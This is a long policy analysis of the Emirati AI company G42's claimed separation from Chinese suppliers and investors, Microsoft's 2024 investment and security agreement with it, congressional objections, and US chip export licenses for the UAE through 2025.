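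G42 denied any ties to the Chinese government and said its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with US partners in advanced technology and "not to engage with Chinese companies", according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 caught in crossfire of US-China trade war*. This is partly believable, because G42 says it began discussing a replacement for its infrastructure with Microsoft in late 2022. But in 2023 G42 was still buying into ByteDance and starting a genome project with BGI. Either the strategy had very large exceptions or G42 later made it sound stricter than it was.

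Commerce did not put G42 on the Entity List. In February 2024, Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed "any physical China presence" (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). Gallagher welcomed the news. But Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that he also said there is no such thing as a private company in China and that any investment there helps fund the Communist Party. By that reasoning, it would matter a great deal who bought G42's stakes.

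### Replacing the Huawei equipment

G42's promise about hardware was the clearest part of the pledge and has the best evidence behind it. Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment, and replacing them without interrupting service to customers was a large job. An operator has to install the new machines alongside the old ones, copy the data across, test the software and then switch customers over. Programs written for a Chinese supplier's AI chips or cloud software may also need rewriting. TNW, a technology news site, reports that G42 moved workloads to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

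Removing a supplier's machines doesn't end the privileged access its engineers may have. The operator has to close their maintenance accounts and remote connections, and replace any passwords or encryption keys they could have known. It should also wipe or destroy the old disks.

An inspector can confirm much of this. She can compare the racks with purchase records and serial numbers, look for disposal certificates, and scan the network for undeclared devices. Each networked device has a hardware address that normally identifies its manufacturer, although it can be disguised. She can also review which accounts have administrator rights. But her findings cover only the buildings she enters, on the day she visits, and she cannot tell whether someone copied data years earlier.

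G42 told CSIS it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42 facilities and seen workers removing and discarding Huawei equipment. Microsoft's account is the best public evidence that G42 kept any part of the pledge. Microsoft had a reason to vouch for G42, because it was investing in the company and wanted US approval to send it chips, but it would also have taken a large risk by lying to the government about something so easy to check.

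The amount is much less certain. According to Nasha Niva, the Journal put the value of the Huawei equipment that G42 removed at $150 million, less than a tenth of the company's figure for all Chinese hardware. The two numbers may be compatible. Other Chinese suppliers could account for much of the difference, the Journal's figure could cover only what G42 removed during Gannon's mission, and G42 may have been counting what it originally paid. A G42 representative admitted that a sizable part of the equipment had already lost much of its value. Its current value would be a better measure of what G42 gave up than the original price, but nobody has published that figure.

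It is also unclear whether the independent audit happened. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, but no public report names an auditor, lists the sites visited or gives a result. Estevez's tour of the headquarters could not have replaced an audit, since most of the relevant equipment would have been in data centers.

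### Who ended up with the Chinese stakes

G42 held its best-known Chinese investments through its 42XFund. The Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US* quoted the fund as saying it had "divested from all its investments in China", but the fund would not comment on individual deals. Two people with knowledge of the sales said the ByteDance shares were among the investments sold.

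A senior G42 representative later told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had "willingly" given up its passive investments in ByteDance and two businesses Huawei had sold a few years earlier, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. If the date is right, G42 acted before Gallagher's letter, though months after Washington made its demands. The representative's list falls short of Xiao's claim about "all" Chinese investments, since it omits the 3D printing company HeyGears and the online shop Jollychic.

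No one has publicly named a buyer. But in July 2024, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund. The article described the fund as still holding stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, which is hard to reconcile with the fund's statement five months earlier that it had divested from everything in China. One possible explanation is that G42 gave up the fund but the fund kept the shares.

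Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also the parent of G42. The transfer from G42 to Lunate therefore kept the Chinese stakes within his business empire. CSIS called the transfer more of a reorganization than a true divestment.

G42 may still have complied with the literal terms of its agreement with BIS. Bloomberg's sources did not know exactly what the company had promised to do with its Chinese assets, and if it had promised only to hold no Chinese shares, selling them to a sister company would have been allowed. But if the aim was to end Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in Chinese technology, the transfer did not do that.

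Such small stakes posed little risk of a technology leak. The transfer is more useful as evidence of how the group handles commitments. Selling shares in a company like ByteDance to an unrelated buyer should have been one of the easiest parts of the pledge, but the shares apparently stayed with the same ultimate owner.

US politicians also seem to have been unclear about how far the sales had gone. In July 2024, the House Select Committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) credited Microsoft with "pledging to wind down" G42's investments in China, although Xiao had said in February that G42 had already sold them.

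### Research partners, customers and staff

Xiao's public statements were less specific about Chinese research partners. He said in December 2023 that Chinese companies were "not leaders" in AI, which suggested that G42 would stop working with them in that field. The January statement about not engaging with Chinese companies suggested the same, but G42 did not list the projects it would end. There is no public record of what happened to BGI's genome work with G42 or to Presight's agreement with the Chinese data company Tongdun. Outsiders could partly check whether such work continued by looking for new scientific papers with authors from both sides, but private software projects would be much harder to find.

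The most important gap concerns customers, because the promise about hardware purchases did not prevent Chinese companies from renting G42's chips. A strategy of not engaging with Chinese companies might rule them out as customers, but G42 did not say whether the strategy also covered their foreign subsidiaries or resellers.

G42 later showed CSIS documents describing stricter customer screening, with particular attention to customers who train the most advanced models. Those are the right customers to watch, since training such models takes a lot of compute. But CSIS saw the procedures, not their results. To test the procedures, an auditor would need the customer list, ownership records, usage logs and a sample of both accepted and rejected applications.

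G42 did not publicly promise to remove anyone over ties to China, and Xiao kept his job even though the Biden administration had raised concerns about the company's leadership. Checking whether G42's managers gave up their posts in Chinese companies would make more sense than removing people based on where they were born, which would have been unfair and a poor way to find leaks.

The Wire China had found several such posts in late 2023, two of them held by Xiao. His remark about not needing a physical presence implied that G42's Chinese offices would close, but he did not say when, or what would happen to their staff. According to EnterpriseAM, a G42 subsidiary had managed the fund before Lunate took over. It is unclear whether the head of the fund's Shanghai office stayed after that change. Chinese corporate records could confirm who holds formal posts, but they would not cover informal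 contacts.

### A costly choice or a change of labels

Some US officials and analysts thought that G42 had really changed sides. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser who had raised concerns about G42 in Abu Dhabi, said in June 2024 that replacing Huawei with Microsoft was generally a "positive development". *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported that the administration wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where the United States had a strong military or economic presence. *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology* (Soliman, 2024) described the Microsoft deal as a new model for protecting American technology while giving partners much of what they wanted.

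The case for this view is strongest on hardware. G42 threw away equipment that worked and became dependent on a government that could cut off its supply of chips. Going back would also be expensive. A Microsoft executive told CSIS that returning to Huawei might soon be technically too difficult. CSIS was skeptical, because large AI companies have enough engineers to switch systems when they need to.

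Skeptics can point to the Lunate transfer and the intelligence that contradicted Xiao. CSIS also noted that China has punished other countries for removing its companies' equipment but did not publicly object when G42 did so, which could mean that the Chinese and Emirati governments had a quiet agreement. This seems to be the weakest of the skeptics' arguments, because Beijing may have kept quiet in the hope of regaining the business. Emirati and Microsoft officials told CSIS researchers that Beijing and Huawei were working hard to win the UAE back, and Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024.

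Both readings are partly right. G42 very likely removed a large amount of Chinese equipment, which reduced the risk of a Chinese supplier spying from inside its data centers. The sale of the stakes looks mostly nominal. The evidence on research partners and customers is too limited to support either reading, and customers would matter most once G42 had thousands of advanced chips to rent out.

It is also unclear how long the choice will last. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS they were willing to separate from China in AI because they believed the United States was ahead, and Xiao had given the same reason in December 2023. But at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate in Virginia in June 2024, Xiao warned US officials that the Chinese company DeepSeek could soon threaten the American lead if Washington did not work with G42. Some of the officials rejected this and argued with colleagues who agreed.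 Seven months later, DeepSeek released a model that shocked Silicon Valley. China still could not supply advanced chips on the scale G42 wanted, which gave the company good reason to stay with its American suppliers, but that reason would weaken if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

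## Microsoft's investment and the objections in Congress, 2024

On April 15, 2024, two months after Xiao said that G42 had sold its Chinese investments, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Microsoft (2024) said that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the two companies would expand cloud and AI services in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. They also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers.

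The deal followed about a year of talks. Smith said Microsoft had "strong encouragement from the US government" to go ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE’s G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024). Xiao would not say how much G42 planned to spend on Microsoft's cloud, so it is unclear how much of the $1.5 billion would come back to Microsoft in fees. G42 executives later told CSIS that they had been looking for a partnership, not capital. Microsoft's leaders apparently decided to invest after seeing G42's plans for a data center in Kenya that could grow to one gigawatt. The stake gave Microsoft some influence but not control, because Sheikh Tahnoon was still G42's controlling shareholder.

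The unusual part of the deal was a binding security contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is between Microsoft and G42, which drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. In a November 2025 post, Microsoft said the agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer screening. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). When the deal was announced, the two governments had no agreement with each other on transfers of sensitive technology.

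### What G42 promised Microsoft

Neither company has published the agreement. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Microsoft executives, who had an interest in making it sound strict. They told Reuters about the rules on customers and model training. CSIS, drawing on press reports, also reported limits on surveillance and on sharing the technology. *AI, Advanced Technology the Focus of Tahnoun Visit*, an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, described the removal of Chinese equipment as another requirement.

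| Safeguard | How it would work | Who checks or enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | G42 finds out who is using Microsoft's technology | G42, with audits by Microsoft |
| No training by Chinese firms | G42 does not let them train AI models with Microsoft's technology | G42, with audits by Microsoft |
| No surveillance | G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for it | Presumably Microsoft |
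| Limits on sharing | G42 needs permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries | Microsoft |
| No Chinese equipment | G42 strips it from its systems | An auditor hired by G42; Microsoft staff saw some of the work |
| Compliance with US rules | G42 follows US regulations as they change | BIS where export controls apply; otherwise Microsoft |

To enforce the ban on Chinese training, G42 would have to screen customers and keep monitoring them after accepting them. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy for weeks, while a service that answers users' questions tends to have busy and quiet hours. People familiar with G42's data centers told Albergotti (2024) of the news site Semafor that the centers can detect changes in computing that suggest a customer is building a very large model.

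The ban has at least two possible gaps. Microsoft has not said publicly whether "Chinese firm" includes a subsidiary in Singapore or a shell company in Dubai. Executives also described the ban as applying to training, so a Chinese customer might still be able to run a finished model.

Microsoft can audit G42's use of its technology, according to DesPardes' *An AI Deal as a Diplomatic Weapon*. A separate audit covered the Chinese equipment. Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to outside checks in 2023, and by July 2024 G42 had hired an auditor, according to several people cited in a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished. Some US officials worried that the large fee G42 was paying created a conflict of interest. Companies usually pay their own auditors, so the fee alone does not discredit the audit, but an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Washington could have reduced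 the problem by choosing the auditor and having G42 pay. There is no public account of what the auditor found.

If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, where a private panel would issue a ruling that both companies have agreed in advance to accept. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to rely on Emirati courts. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft says it could have G42's assets seized in many countries. The threat is plausible because G42 does business well beyond the Gulf. For example, it was training models at data centers in California and Texas, and a US court could order the seizure of any equipment it owned there.

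But arbitration can take years and is usually confidential, so Congress and the public might not learn of a breach. It is also much more useful for recovering money than for recovering technology. Once someone has copied a model or trained one on rented chips, seizing G42's assets would not reverse the copying or training.

The unpublished terms include the size of the penalties, what counts as a breach, how often Microsoft can audit, and whether it must tell the US government what it finds. The public cannot know whether the penalties are closer to $10 million, which would mean little to a company like G42, or $1 billion, which might change its behavior.

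### The planned second phase

On the day of the announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the deal did not authorize the transfer of AI models or the chips that run them. This was true of the first phase, in which G42 would mainly move its systems to Azure. But in May, Smith told Reuters that a second phase could include advanced chips and model weights, though he gave no firm timetable. Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) reported that the companies were already in preliminary talks about the second phase.

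The second phase would put much more at risk because large numbers of controlled chips would sit in buildings that G42 and its data center company, Khazna, had built. In the first phase, G42 was mostly a customer of Microsoft's cloud. Executives told CSIS in late 2024 that three such centers were under way for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. Based on CSIS estimates for each site, they could hold a total of 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

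Protecting model weights was an unsolved problem. Smith said that companies could not encrypt weights while a model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering what he called a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with its own entry restrictions. Other people in the discussions suggested putting a kill switch on the chips or controlling the whole operation from the United States. Microsoft executives said the companies might later take the technology to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt, where they would have to repeat any security arrangements under different laws and with different partners.

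For the second phase, Microsoft needed a license from BIS to send advanced chips to the UAE but not to send model weights, because the United States did not yet restrict exports of AI models. *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI* (Alper and Bing, 2024) reported that US companies could sell such models to almost anyone without government oversight. Unless the rules changed, Microsoft's contract with G42 would have been the main legal protection for any weights it sent.

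### Would Huawei have taken Microsoft's place?

Raimondo, a lead negotiator in the talks with G42, presented the deal as a choice between the United States and China. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) quoted her remark to the New York Times about emerging technology: "You cannot be both in China's camp and our camp." That June, Tarun Chhabra, the White House technology adviser, said that G42 was working very closely with Huawei and that the United States had an interest in changing that.

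Supporters of the investment assume that the UAE will build AI infrastructure with or without American companies. They argue that if American companies refuse, Huawei can supply the equipment and put its engineers inside Emirati networks, where Washington will have little influence. A deal with Microsoft makes the UAE dependent on an American supplier and lets the United States attach conditions. Microsoft executives told CSIS that Chinese companies would have seized the opportunity if Microsoft had not.

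Supporters also hoped to repeat the approach elsewhere. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced $1 billion of projects in Kenya, where Huawei had helped build and finance a "smart city" called Konza Technopolis. Smith said the partnership with G42 could bring cloud computing and AI to poorer countries about a decade sooner than otherwise.

Some people who were suspicious of China supported this argument. Mike Gallagher, who had asked the Commerce Department in January to consider blacklisting G42, welcomed the investment and said "America needs the UAE on our team", according to AGSI. Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the House China committee, told Politico he had "complete confidence" that the administration had done the necessary research.

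The claim about Huawei is convincing for ordinary servers, networks and cloud services, because Huawei had already sold G42 data center equipment. It is less convincing for advanced AI chips, which China could not supply on the scale G42 wanted. The argument therefore supports the first phase of the deal better than the second. If G42 could not get advanced chips elsewhere, Washington could take its time and ask for stronger safeguards.

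Supporters could reply that the phases were hard to separate. G42 was giving up Chinese equipment because it expected American chips in return, and a long delay might have made it regret the bargain. Microsoft told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting Washington's slow approvals "to the extreme" as it tried to win the Emiratis back. This risk justifies deciding on licenses promptly, but not granting them on weak terms.

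It's also difficult to say how much of the change at G42 was due to Microsoft's investment. Xiao had promised to phase out Huawei purchases the previous December, after threats from Washington. But G42 had begun discussing the removal of Chinese technology with Microsoft by late 2023, according to AGSI, so the prospect of a partnership may have made the promise easier. In June 2024, Chhabra was still talking about a transition away from an "untrusted vendor". By September, people familiar with G42's older data centers told Albergotti that the company had removed every part with ties to China, even unplugged ones.

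Removing Huawei also did not address the risk that Chinese customers would rent American chips. Some officials praised the deal for displacing Huawei, but concern about what G42 might do with the replacement technology soon dominated the debate in Congress.

### The objections in Congress

Lawmakers became more concerned in May 2024, after Microsoft and the Commerce Department began briefing them on the deal. Senator Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, accused the department of pushing companies into deals that might endanger national security. The committee's Democratic chairman, Mark Warner, supported deals like Microsoft's but wanted any agreement to protect the most valuable American technology.

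The briefings seem to have made matters worse. A Republican staff member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee told Politico that Commerce had described the deal as purely commercial, while Microsoft had called it Raimondo's "brainchild". Commerce said its authority over the deal was limited to export controls. A senior administration official said the White House had encouraged American companies to explore opportunities in the UAE but did not vet the terms of particular transactions.

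These statements do not make clear whether anyone in the government had taken responsibility for the contract as a whole. Microsoft had drafted it in consultation with US officials, and the word "intergovernmental" in its title implied some official backing. But officials could have commented on the draft without deciding that its safeguards were adequate. Smith told Reuters that the provisions for Raimondo's approval were "informal", but that she made it pretty clear whether she approved of something.

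The committee staff member also alleged that Raimondo had already promised G42 licenses for future chip exports. A Commerce official called this incorrect and said it reflected a misunderstanding of how export controls work. Commerce added that several departments would review any license application.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher as head of the China committee, put their objections in a letter to Jake Sullivan on July 10. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published it. They did not ask the administration to cancel the deal, and they said they supported its efforts to work with companies like Microsoft. They had three main requests:

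- The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, should examine the ties of G42 and its affiliates to the Chinese state, Communist Party and military. It should also assess the risk that the partnership would pass American technology to China. The committees wanted the results before Microsoft transferred any technology, services or research.
- Before approving the second phase, officials should brief the committees on the existing intelligence about the deal and on the planned safeguards.
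- The government should work with Congress and industry on rules for whether, when, how and with whom the United States shares chips and model weights.

The lawmakers feared most that sensitive technology would reach China, directly or through Chinese-linked companies. Their request covered research and engineering advances as well as hardware, and so extended to know-how, which a chip license barely covers. They also raised G42's activities in digital surveillance, defense and biotechnology. Alper and Bing report that an aide to the China committee pointed to earlier links between G42 staff and DarkMatter.

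Some of the letter's evidence was thin. McCaul and Moolenaar wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked organizations, including some that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They named none of these organizations and cited no source for the claim. They also wrote that the UAE's president had discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing "earlier this month", but the Chinese news report they cited was from May 30. The talks showed that the Emirati government was still discussing AI with China after G42's supposed break, though not that G42 was involved.

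The lawmakers' complaint about procedure was stronger. They objected that the partnership was moving quickly toward an unprecedented transfer of sensitive technology without consultation with Congress or clearly defined regulations. Microsoft says it consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response to their suggestions. In their letter, the lawmakers acknowledged many productive conversations with the company, but they lacked a full account from the administration. By late May, according to the Republican staff member, Microsoft had briefed the Foreign Affairs Committee twice and Commerce had briefed it once. Another person following the issue in Congress told Politico that lawmakers wanted to hear from a government employee, not from someone with a financial interest in the deal.

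They were only partly right about regulations. BIS already had a licensing rule for chips, although it left officials wide discretion over the conditions. It had no rule for model weights. In May, McCaul and a bipartisan group had advanced a bill to give the government clearer powers over exports of AI models, and Commerce was considering its own restrictions.

Outside Congress, some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would completely separate from China. The administration slowed approvals for large chip shipments to the whole Gulf while it worked out a regional policy. TechCentral reported that officials were also worried about Microsoft's cybersecurity failures, which a recent government report had harshly criticized.

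### The administration's reply and the first licenses

The public replies to the letter were polite but did not commit anyone to the intelligence assessment. A National Security Council spokesperson told Bloomberg (2024) that the administration was in regular contact with Congress and that Sullivan looked forward to continuing to work with McCaul. Microsoft said that US national security would remain a principal priority. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the two countries had made substantial progress on protecting critical technologies.

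It remains unclear whether the National Intelligence Council wrote the assessment the letter requested. Such assessments are often classified, so it may have written one in secret. The letter asked for a joint judgment by analysts from several agencies, which would have been more independent than the CIA's work in Abu Dhabi. That work was not a substitute because it came from an officer who was also coaching G42.

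The administration still approved chip exports to the UAE that year. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported in December that the administration had licensed exports to a Microsoft-operated site there. One source dated the approval to September, about two months after the letter. Albergotti had reported on September 13 that the United States had approved Nvidia chips for G42 itself earlier in the year. These may have been separate approvals or different descriptions of one arrangement.

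According to Axios, the license for Microsoft's site required the company to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and people on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions. The restrictions also covered anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. People from the embargoed countries could not use the site to train models. The reported terms don't make clear whether they could run models that were already trained.

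BIS had thus made one of Microsoft's private promises, the ban on Chinese training, a condition of a government license. This partly met McCaul and Moolenaar's demand for much stronger protections for the second phase than for the first. But the license was as hard for outsiders to examine as the contract. Commerce and Microsoft declined to comment on it, and the public learned its terms from anonymous sources.

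### Private contracts as a substitute for export controls

A private contract can cover activities that export controls miss. In 2024, Microsoft's agreement with G42 limited the training of models on rented chips, which US rules regulated only through license conditions, and it could have governed model weights, which no export rule covered. Companies can also change a contract faster than BIS can change a regulation. A contract can remain in force after a license requirement ends, as the requirement for the UAE did in July 2026, but Microsoft has not published enough to show which of G42's promises would still apply.

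A contract mainly protects the parties to it. If a Chinese developer used a shell company to train a military model on G42's chips, G42 would still collect rent and Microsoft might lose nothing. The United States would be harmed, but it is not a party to the contract and probably could not claim a penalty. Microsoft could decide to give G42 only a quiet warning.

By contrast, breaking the conditions of an export license violates US law. The government can investigate, impose fines, prosecute in serious cases and refuse further exports. It can do so even if the company holding the license would prefer not to pursue the matter.

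Asked in June 2024 how the United States would enforce such agreements, Chhabra said it would "vary by context". He said it might involve talks between governments, or pressure from an American supplier that wanted to keep working with the US government. Microsoft has strong reasons to avoid a scandal, because it sells a great deal to federal agencies and needs export licenses, and a leak through G42 could put both at risk.

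Microsoft also has reasons not to report violations. It owns part of G42 and earns money from it as a cloud customer. It expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centers in the UAE by the end of 2025. If it reported a serious violation, Washington might stop issuing licenses and leave those data centers short of chips. Microsoft has also advocated wider Emirati access to chips. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a top Microsoft executive predicted that a later license for Microsoft could lead to approvals for other US companies and possibly for G42. This does not mean Microsoft would hide a leak, but wanting G42 to get more chips puts it in an awkward position to judge whether G42 deserves them.

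Smith's board seat creates a smaller conflict of the same kind. He can ask G42's managers questions that an outsider cannot. But as a director he would normally have to act in G42's interests and keep its secrets, which may limit what he can tell the US government.

Microsoft's record with the Pentagon is a reason not to rely too heavily on a supplier's desire to keep government business. In 2025 the news organization ProPublica found that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. American staff with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge their work. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention the company's operations in China or its foreign engineers. The case did not involve G42, but it suggests that even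 an important government customer may not learn how Microsoft manages a Chinese security risk unless it asks the right questions.

Microsoft would find some violations much easier to notice than others. At a site it operates, it can see who has an account and how much computing each account uses. It would see less of what happens inside encrypted services that Core42 runs for Emirati customers, and it may see nothing in data centers it has no role in. G42 told CSIS that it wanted to build 10 to 100 times as much capacity as it had planned with Microsoft. It was also buying from other chip companies, including Cerebras and Qualcomm. Microsoft's right to audit G42's use of its technology would probably not extend to those companies' technology.

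The contract would be weakest if the UAE government ordered G42 to break it. The order could come from Sheikh Tahnoon, who is both the national security adviser and G42's chairman. G42 might tell the arbitrators that it had no legal choice, and whether that would excuse it depends on unpublished terms. Even if Microsoft won, the award would be against G42, not the Emirati state, and the chips would still be in the UAE. Microsoft could stop providing software and support and withdraw its staff, but it could not prevent the authorities from entering the building.

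Some US officials saw the spread of advanced chips as comparable to nuclear proliferation, TechCentral reported. But when the United States began civil nuclear cooperation with the UAE in 2009, the two governments signed an agreement that placed obligations on the Emirati state itself, whereas G42 made its promises to Microsoft. The two countries' presidents reached an agreement on AI cooperation in September 2024, according to CSIS, but it is not clear that this made the UAE answerable for G42's promises.

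If the Emirati government ordered a breach, Washington's most effective response would probably be to stop further chip exports. G42 needed a continuing supply to build on the scale it wanted, and chips become outdated within a few years. Microsoft could withhold its own business, but only the US government could stop other American suppliers from taking its place.

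## The Abu Dhabi campus agreement and G42's first chip license, 2025

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports worldwide. According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Winter-Levy, 2025), the administration did this because its negotiations over G42 and Microsoft had taken months and officials thought repeating the process country by country would be far too slow. The White House (2025) said the rule would keep critical technology from moving offshore while ensuring that the world's AI ran on "American rails".

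The rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept almost unrestricted access to US chips, and adversaries such as China remained effectively blocked. The UAE was in the middle tier, along with most of the world. Each country in that tier had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. The law firm Perkins Coie calculated that this equaled roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances. BIS would presume approval of exports within the quota and denial of exports above it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

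The UAE could have received chips beyond its quota through trusted companies. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7 percent of its total computing power in any one middle-tier country. G42 could have applied to become a "validated end user" with its own allowance, which the shipping company TecEx put at the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

To qualify, G42 would first have had to satisfy BIS about its security. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) listed requirements for ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including a demanding US government standard for cloud services. G42 would also have had to promise not to use the chips for abuses such as large-scale surveillance. It is unclear whether BIS would have accepted a company whose chairman was the host country's national security adviser.

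The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. It covered only closed models above a threshold that no existing model met, but it would have given the government some authority over leaks of model weights, which chip licenses did not address.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Industry critics argued that so many restrictions on American chips would drive most of the world to Chinese suppliers. The House committee on China supported the rule. In April, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended changes that would make it easy to export small numbers of chips but keep cap-like limits on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because those two countries could leapfrog the United States in AI.

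The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

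After the withdrawal, chip exports to the UAE still needed a license because the October 2023 requirement remained in force. But the quota was gone, along with the published security standard that G42 would have had to meet to exceed it. Officials would now negotiate both the number of chips and the terms.

### The May 2025 framework

On May 15, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover 10 square miles and use nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Under the plan described in the release, the computing power would be reserved for large US cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", and the two governments would work together on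 stronger customer screening.

The campus was part of a broader framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) said the United States would support the first gigawatt of the campus, which would meet "robust US security standards". It also said the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. A joint working group was to start within 30 days. Unlike Microsoft's 2024 contract with G42, this was a commitment by the Emirati state, but neither government's public summary specifies a number of chips, a right of inspection or a penalty for diversion.

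G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) announced the project about a week after Trump's visit. Nvidia would supply GB300 systems, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026.

The chip numbers came from anonymous sources. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported that the draft deal would allow 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year through 2027, with 400,000 going to American companies operating in the UAE and 100,000 to G42. According to Malay Mail (2025), Reuters' sources said that the arrangement might last until 2030 and that a working group would later decide the security requirements and what counted as an advanced chip.

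Over the life of the deal, G42's share would have been equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, about four times what Biden's Diffusion Rule would have let it buy. That ratio fits TecEx's figure of 320,000 for a validated company. The larger change was that the draft deal set G42's allowance before it had proved its security, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it would have had to prove its security before getting a large allowance.

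Washington also asked the UAE to invest in the United States. Under the May accord, the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar with American investment, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article. The UAE had already pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but it has not broken the pledge down into specific projects. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output.

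### How many chips five gigawatts would hold

Just Security estimated that 35,000 GB300 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. That is nearly 3 kilowatts per chip, including power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, the whole five-gigawatt campus would hold roughly 1.75 million GB300s.

Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted in The National (2025), estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which implies 2 kilowatts a chip. The B200 is a slightly older model that uses less power, and Heim may also have allowed less for overheads. He considered the campus bigger than any other major AI project announced by then.

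The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need about 70,000 GB300s, and the full gigawatt about 350,000. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would need three and a half years to fill the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

If 1 percent of the campus's chips went missing, that would be 17,500 chips, enough to fill a 50-megawatt data center in China. A Chinese developer could also secretly rent that many without removing any from the campus.

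### The licenses of 2025

For months after Trump's visit, BIS issued no licenses for the UAE. When it did, it started with American companies.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | What is public about the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Microsoft | 21,500 A100 equivalents | Cybersecurity and national security conditions; reported limits on Chinese users |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100 equivalents, as GB300s | "Updated and stringent" safeguards |
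| Reported in October 2025 | US companies, including Oracle | Several billion dollars' worth | Matching Emirati investment |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |

Microsoft counts its chips in units of the A100, a model Nvidia introduced in 2020, and this has caused some confusion. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) said the September licenses covered more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, but a GB300 can do roughly eight times as much arithmetic as an A100, so the real number of GB300s was probably below 10,000. G42's first license under Trump was therefore several times larger than the one Microsoft had received two months earlier.

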